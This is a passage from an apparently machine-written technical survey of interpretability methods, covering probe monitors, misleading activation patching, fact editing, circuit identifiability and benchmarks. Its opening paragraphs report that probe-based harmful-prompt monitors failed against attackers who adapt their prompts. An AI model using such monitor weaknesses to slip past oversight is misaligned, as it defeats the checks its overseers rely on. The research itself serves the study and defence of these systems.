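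Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, which can hide a harmful passage in a long document. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The average is 0.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which raises the alarm, but −0.988 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, which doesn't. Kramár and colleagues' alternative, MultiMax, uses the highest token score instead, which is 5 in both prompts. The full version applies several scoring rules and adds up the highest score from each. MultiMax did better on long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as conversations with several turns.

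They also used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or the model alone, although the error bars were wide. None of their techniques significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the defence.

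## Interventions that mislead, 2023–2026

Researchers often follow a probing result with an intervention, as Marks and Tegmark did with their truth direction. But an intervention can change a model's answer exactly as predicted and still support a false account of how the model normally reaches its answers.

### Patching a single direction

Patching a whole activation swaps everything it contains. At the final token of a John and Mary prompt, GPT-2 Small's residual stream carries the position of the repeated name along with much else, and a researcher may want to change only the position. If that information lies along one direction $v$, of length one, the researcher can overwrite that direction alone:

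$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the run being patched and $h'$ is the corresponding activation from the other run. The patch leaves the component of $h$ orthogonal to $v$ unchanged.

To find $v$, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $v$ until patching along it changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The training rewards only the change in output, regardless of how patching along $v$ produces it.

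Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the route can be one the model never normally takes. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden values:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Suppose the input is 1 and the patches come from a run with the input 3, where $h' = (3, 0, 3)$.

| Direction patched | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
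|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

In the last row, $v \cdot h' = 3/\sqrt{2}$ and $v \cdot h = 1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$. The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, the same as the network gives for the other input.

The value $h_1$ differs between the two runs but has no connection to the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is 0 for every input. Patching along a direction $v$ that combines them writes part of the difference in $h_1$ into $h_2$. The patch leaves $h_3$, which normally carries $x$ to the output, at 1. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network computes its output from a copy of $x$ stored along $v$. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

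### The illusion in GPT-2

A transformer's MLPs have both ingredients. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity can't affect the MLP's output, though they can still carry information about the prompt. The MLP's output matrix can also write along any direction in the stream, including one that later heads read, even if it never does so on ordinary prompts.

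Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect-object circuit, where S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 supply the position signal that steers the later name-mover heads away from the repeated name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in that MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the final token. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, trying to make the model give the wrong name.

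| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual-stream direction, connected part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching along the MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, yet patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the effect also disappeared when they deleted the part of the direction that can't influence the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they deleted the part that the three main name movers' queries can't read.)

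Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test prompts used different names, objects and templates from the training prompts. DAS also found a direction with an even stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones, so a patch there can succeed without relying on anything the MLP has learned.

Makelov et al. (2023) found a starker example of misleading patching in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a direction in an MLP layer's activations so that patching along it would make the model give one subject's answer for the other. These patches often worked, but the effect vanished when they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output. Patching the whole MLP layer also did almost nothing.

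### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such patches can use normally inactive pathways, but regard this as a discovery about how the network represents information. Geiger also co-authored the conference version of the paper they were answering (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

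Their main technical objection is that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. In the toy network, $h_3$ carries the signal. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their method, patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.4 instead of 3, which is 20% of the full effect, so $h_3$ would count as illusory.

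This calculation is flawed because the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and the connected part has a length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length one, it raises the output to 3, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale, but they expect this to make $h_3$ look worse. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish $h_3$ from the illusory direction in this example, because the illusory direction's connected part also gives 3. The output depends on a single direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, and every connected part points along it, so the toy network can't show whether the test works.

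Their more general point holds up better. Some of the ordinary variation in activations has no effect on later layers, so a direction that tracks this variation accurately will often have a disconnected part, which does not make it faulty. The MLP direction is suspect because it lost most of its effect without that part, while the residual-stream direction lost little.

Wu and colleagues also consider the effect in the MLP too small to matter. The patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own DAS studies, so they interpret the result as a failure to find anything. They add that the share of the logit difference removed can be misleading, since a patch that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference and changes nothing of interest. This is true, but GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5 before the patch.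 Removing 46.7% of it would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one component.

Heimersheim and Nanda warned that counting flipped answers can miss a component that supplies only part of a signal, and experiments by Wu and colleagues show this happening. Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each layer-8 head separately, and every head scored 0%, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. When they trained a direction on all the heads together, leaving out either of those two lowered the score most.

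Their criticism of the fact-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was learned from one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it only had to produce one particular answer. Success on that test is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts in general. In the 2024 version, Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

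What remains in dispute is how to describe a component whose parts cancel out. The toy network's output can be written as

$$y = x - x + x$$

The direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $x$ to the output, the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $-x$, and $h_3$ contributes $x$. The first two contributions cancel, and patching along only the first direction breaks this cancellation. Wu and colleagues consider this a legitimate second description of the network, which a good method should be able to find. Makelov and colleagues agree that the choice of description is arbitrary in the toy network, where rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the real one.

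They argue that it isn't arbitrary in GPT-2, because attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, and a rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the two. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain strong signals that happen to cancel. The result with random weights supports them, as does the patch's effect on the MLP's own output, which barely depended on name order before the patch but depended on it strongly afterwards. The MLP direction can steer the model, as Wu and colleagues maintain, but the evidence suggests that the model doesn't use it on ordinary prompts.

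Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through it. They also recommend checking how a direction works as well as whether it changes the output.

### Activations the model would never produce

A patch that replaces only part of an activation combines two activations that the model produced separately, and the model may never produce that combination itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's activations for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ produces $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that some swap will always land outside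 the region the activations occupy, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from natural ones. The methods were adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds activations from a small number of learned features), and a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

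The difference is harmless if later computation ignores it. If the next matrix $W$ sends a change $\delta$ to zero, then

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh + W\delta = Wh$$

and everything computed from $Wh$ stays the same. The same can hold for nonlinear computation. Suppose later layers use only the sign of a number that is usually around 2 in long sentences and 5 in short ones. Patching a 5 into a long sentence produces an unnatural combination, but the model behaves as before.

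Whether a change is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. If a change cancels out by the last layer, a claim about the whole model can still hold, but a claim about an intermediate layer may be wrong. A researcher might also make such a change on purpose, to test whether it affects the model's output.

A harmful case arises when the unnatural activation switches on a part of the network that is silent for natural ones. Grant and colleagues built a small example with four inputs and three units:

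$$u_1 = g(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = g(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = g(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

As before, $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of natural activation, and the average A activation minus the average B activation is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to the B activations should turn them into A activations.

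| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both altered activations to A, so the intervention looks like a complete success from the outputs alone. But the first is assigned to A entirely because of $u_3$, which is zero for every natural activation, so it isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises A. The second is assigned to A because of $u_1$, which one kind of A activation also uses.

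Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural A activations. That point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are zero, so the network no longer assigns it to A. They take this to confirm that the original effect depended on leaving the natural range. However, the point is exactly the average of the two A activations, so staying between natural activations doesn't guarantee a natural result. The correction also removes the effect that ran through $u_1$.

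An unnatural activation can also cause errors in contexts that nobody tested. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. When the signal is 0, the first altered activation is still classified as A. When it is 0.9, the activation is classified as C because the abnormal activity in $u_3$ adds to the signal. No natural activation would be classified as C at that level. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their patched activations fall outside the natural range and to repeat the patches in varied contexts.

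One attempt to prevent the problem adds a term to the DAS training objective. The term penalises patched activations that lie far from the average of natural activations with the same intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

Grant and colleagues compared training on this penalty alone with ordinary DAS on artificial data. The penalty reduced the distance from the natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was above 99% with both methods. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that patched activations are natural. The directions trained with the penalty also worked better on groups of classes absent from training, and the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on those groups. This is a good reason to measure the distance, though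 the evidence comes only from a small artificial network. A smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Finding a fact and editing it

A patching result can also be sound but a poor guide to which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle-layer MLPs recall facts, and chose which MLP to edit accordingly. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. Their choice relied on the plausible assumption that the best layer to edit is the one where tracing finds the fact.

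Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. For each one, they measured how much of the right answer's probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers. Separately, they used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain it achieved:

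$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}$$

The strength of a fact's tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to how well an edit there would work. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects far from the usual editing layers, for instance at layers 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them at the usual layers.

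Hase and colleagues then checked how well the layer and the tracing effect predicted the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures overstate the contrast, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of what the layer explained was probably ROME's failure at the last layer.

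The conclusion also held when Hase and colleagues tried three editing methods besides ROME and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a task that closely resembled tracing itself, where the researchers added noise to the subject and edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise.

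"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) suggests that many layers could store a given fact and that only some happen to do so. Information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. The paper leaves this as a hypothesis and notes that it seems hard to reconcile with evidence that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

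Makelov and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism by which a ROME edit can work whether or not the edited MLP stores the fact. ROME changes the MLP's output matrix from $W$ to $W + ab^{\top}$, which adds $(b \cdot h)\,a$ to the output for neuron activity $h$. Patching along a direction $v$ adds $(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,Wv$, where $h'$ is the activity being patched in. In both cases, the activity along one direction determines how much is added along another, so a ROME edit can act through an unused pathway just as an illusory patch does. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they kept only the connected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

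An edit is meant to change the model, so it can legitimately work through a pathway the model did not previously use. Its success therefore does not show that the edited layer had stored the fact, though researchers often use edits to confirm where something is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ask how strong that evidence is and argue that a fair assessment needs the best possible intervention at a location.

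Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing and editing answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where activations carry information about the right answer during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Tracing did help identify which token to edit. It pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Knowing where information travels is useful, but it can't replace trying the edit at several layers.

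### Words, roles and why patching works

It is not obvious that patching should work at all. Replacing thousands of numbers in the middle of a computation could easily produce nonsense, yet the model usually carries on as if it had read a slightly different text. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, explain this with a simple model of what an activation contains. They treat a sentence as a set of words, called fillers, each attached to a role such as subject or object. Every filler has a vector $f_i$ and every role a vector $r_i$, and the activation is approximately

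$$h \approx W\, \text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other to give a grid, and vec flattens the grid into a list. "The actor will see the chef" has three terms, one each for its subject, verb and object. "Actor" has the same filler vector whether it is the subject or the object, but the role vector makes the two terms different.

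If two sentences differ only in their subject, all the other terms cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other:

$$h_{\text{linguist}} - h_{\text{actor}} \approx W\, \text{vec}\big((f_{\text{linguist}} - f_{\text{actor}}) \otimes r_{\text{subject}}\big)$$

Zhang and McCoy used this to construct patches. Their prompts had the form "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". They took a real activation from only one of the two prompts and used the formula to predict how the other would differ. They then compared the recovery scores with those from ordinary patching across layers and token positions:

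| Model | Correlation with ordinary patching | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.9998 | 0.00098 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99999 | 0.00052 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99991 | 0.00135 |

The constructed patches also reproduced the usual shift in where patching works, from the subject in early layers to the final token in late layers.

On this account, patching works because it changes one term of a sum and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting activation is close to what the model would have computed for another ordinary sentence, so later layers can process it normally. This would explain why patches between closely matched prompts tend to avoid the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues describe. A direction trained by DAS may still produce them, because nothing requires it to correspond to a change of word or role.

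The near-perfect match was easier to achieve than it looks. Much of each constructed patch was a real activation, so the formula had to supply only the difference made by the subject. The comparison also used average scores, which can hide errors on individual prompts. Because only the subject changed, a model with a separate, unrelated vector for each possible subject would predict the same kind of difference. The patching results therefore support the idea that activations are sums of separate terms, but they don't show that "actor" has the same filler vector in every role. Zhang and McCoy found better evidence that it does in an exploratory experiment, where the formula still worked for combinations of word and role that they had left out of the training data.

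All the sentences in these tests followed a fixed subject-verb-object template, with 77 occupations and five verbs, and Zhang and McCoy specified the roles themselves. It is not yet known whether the account extends to sentences with nested clauses or several possible analyses. The account also describes only what an activation contains, so even a patch that fits it perfectly doesn't show which heads and MLPs produced the subject's term or which ones use it.

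## Whether a finding picks out one mechanism, 2024–2026

A researcher can apply a method correctly and still find several contradictory explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, under stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output equals $X$. The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, measured here by setting everything outside the circuit to zero. A stricter test also sets one unit to 1 while $X$ is 0, which makes the full network output 1.

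| Proposed circuit | Output with everything else at zero | Prediction if A is set to 1 | Prediction if B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Always right | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| B alone | Always right | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| A and B | Always right | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |
| Neither | Wrong when $X$ is 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

Three circuits pass the usual test: one with only unit A, one with only unit B, and one with both. The first two are equally small, and no preference for simplicity can decide between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Only the circuit with both units passes the stricter test. But the researcher knew which units to set in this example, and finding the right interventions in a large network is an unsolved problem.

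### Every circuit in a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

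They then looked for ways to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Often, several labels fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both its inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If a researcher counts any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but with a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in all.

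Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested every candidate placement with interchange interventions, and 159 passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since two circuits count separately even if they differ by one connection that hardly matters. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The basic difficulty remains, though, because two different algorithms passed the same causal test in the same network.

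As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though more than four gates made no further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

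Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so these results don't show how many explanations a typical language-model finding has. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### Maps that do the model's work

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function $\phi$. The researcher applies $\phi$ to the activations from two runs, swaps the coordinates that are supposed to hold one variable, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into network activations.

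Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, even when the test covers every swap between inputs. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
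4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that an activation identifies the input it came from. A sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can therefore act as a lookup table that gives the values of the algorithm's variables for each input. After the swap, $\phi^{-1}$ can supply an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, since the third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to distinguish its inputs and produce an output.

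Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, an algorithm that first compares each pair fitted the network's early layers much better than its third layer, which seems to show where the network makes the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm fitted all the layers almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the comparisons happen. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map got more than 80% of the swaps right.

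They also used sentences like the John and Mary prompts with Pythia language models of four sizes. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size, which could not do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps approached a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

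The experiments also showed the limits of the theorem, which guarantees that a map exists but not that it can be learned. For the matching task, an algorithm that copies the first item stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear maps also failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

The same problem arose earlier with over-powerful probes. A flexible $\phi$ can learn the algorithm just as a large probe can learn random labels, so intervening through a trained map allows as much freedom to fit the data as training a classifier. Sutter and colleagues point out that probing researchers never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity, and they have no principled answer for maps either.

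### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The software had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some showed a response by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this with a BERT model whose weights are all random. On 300 sentences from film reviews, the model's activations showed many apparent correlations with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because random layers can preserve information about the words, as they did in ELMo.

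The paper proposes running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just enough for the usual threshold of 0.05.

On film reviews, probes on the pretrained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, it could distinguish them only at the middle layers. At the other layers, a probe could do about as well without anything BERT had learned, though those layers may still contain the information.

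In Pythia-160M, researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, then trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, while probes after the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the final layers of the fully trained model did clearly better than those on the random layers. So the trained layers added to the linear information about location, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

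Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges, and it can't decide between two explanations that both clear it. The paper therefore argues for treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify which questions $q$ about the network the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation $e$ minimises the average error

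$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If even the best explanation has a large error, none of the permitted forms suits the network. If several tie, researchers should report them all, because more precise estimates won't break the tie.

### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit could have been very different with another kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeated the test with other reasonable choices, such as ablating every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which would mean that the circuit preferred the wrong name. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

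The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging the logit differences first gives $2/2.5 = 80\%$, while averaging the percentages for each prompt gives $(50\% + 200\%)/2 = 125\%$. On the indirect-object prompts, the second method also gave much higher scores. Results varied so widely between prompts that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single examples.

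The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. One of the tiny transformers that Conmy and colleagues used to test ACDC, their search algorithm, calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Swapping in an activation from another prompt therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Replacing the activation with zeros removes this position information, so the connection becomes essential. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with swapped activations but compared its results with the correct circuit for zeroed activations. ACDC and two other methods scored perfectly when compared with the correct circuit for swapped activations. Researchers therefore need to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task before they can say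 which circuit is right.

### Testing circuits against chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. If a circuit is equivalent to the model, each should outperform the other on about half of the examples. If the circuit contains everything the task needs, removing it should leave a model whose scores are unrelated to the full model's. To check for unnecessary connections, the paper compares the effect of removing each of the circuit's connections with that of removing a connection added at random.

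| Circuit | Equivalent to the model | Contains everything needed | No unnecessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built into tiny models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (later years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing these strict standards doesn't make a circuit worthless. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes unless the test finds a significant fault, which it could miss with too little data.

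### The MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, tried to make methods comparable by fixing the prompts, the replacement inputs and the scoring. Their benchmark covers four language models and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. To avoid depending on one arbitrary circuit size, it measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

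$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

A high CPR means the method finds components that help the model give the right answer. A CMD near 0 means the circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of any components that work against the right answer.

One version of EAP-IG, the gradient-based method, did best overall. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, its CMD was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). Patching each connection individually scored 0.02 there but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of removing single connections may not predict the effect of removing many together.

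They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, to check whether each method found the right connections. Random rankings scored an AUC of 0.44. The version of EAP-IG that did best on faithfulness scored 0.71, while simpler attribution patching scored between 0.73 and 0.78. This is only one artificial model, but the result suggests that the method that finds the most faithful circuits isn't necessarily the best at identifying the true connections.

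A second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a specific variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The sum $17 + 25$ has a carry and $30 + 47$ doesn't, so if the researcher has found the carry variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. DAS did best overall, but at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B only 65% of such swaps gave the predicted answer. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

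*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. Combining several methods raised the best CPR for GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task from 2.30 to 2.43. At that level, the circuits' average preference for the right name is more than twice the full model's, so a high CPR does not indicate that a circuit reproduces the model. Another team discarded connections whose effects changed sign between samples of prompts and did especially well on CMD, but no method was best on both scores.

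The one team that worked on variables extended DAS with nonlinear functions. When the variable was the country a city belongs to, the average score across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that part of such a gain may come from the functions themselves learning the variable, which Sutter and colleagues' results suggest is possible, and they call for more controls. A simpler nonlinear method did about as well as a more complex one, so extra flexibility doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement.

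### Narrowing the choice

Restricting the map is the most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think that the model stores the relevant variables linearly. But a linear map will miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, and it can still give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes matched an algorithm more accurately than the model could do the task, and Makelov and colleagues' DAS direction worked even in an MLP with random weights.

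Testing on new kinds of input is a better safeguard against a map that has memorised its answers. Sutter and colleagues' perfect nonlinear maps failed on unfamiliar names, and MIB's private test set for the indirect-object task contains only names and objects that competitors haven't seen. But new inputs can't separate A from B in the two-unit network, because each circuit gives the right output for every input. Telling them apart requires further interventions on the network itself. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring researchers to account for the components they leave out of an explanation, which they can often ignore under current tests.

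Some explanations may differ without conflicting. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, one account of a network might describe its algorithm and another its attention heads, and both could be correct. This doesn't reconcile the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They fixed the behaviour and the level of description in advance, and their two algorithms have different intermediate steps for the same network.

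Others would judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model, as Wu and colleagues did when they defended DAS. If an engineer only wants to change an answer, it may not matter which of two working explanations is true. But it matters a great deal if the two predict different behaviour in a new situation, which can happen even when they agree on every test so far. A claim of usefulness also needs a baseline, since a method might do just as well on its benchmark when applied to a random network. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and these standards would apply whether an explanation is judged by its usefulness or its truth.

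## Testing whether models can report their own internal states, 2024–2026

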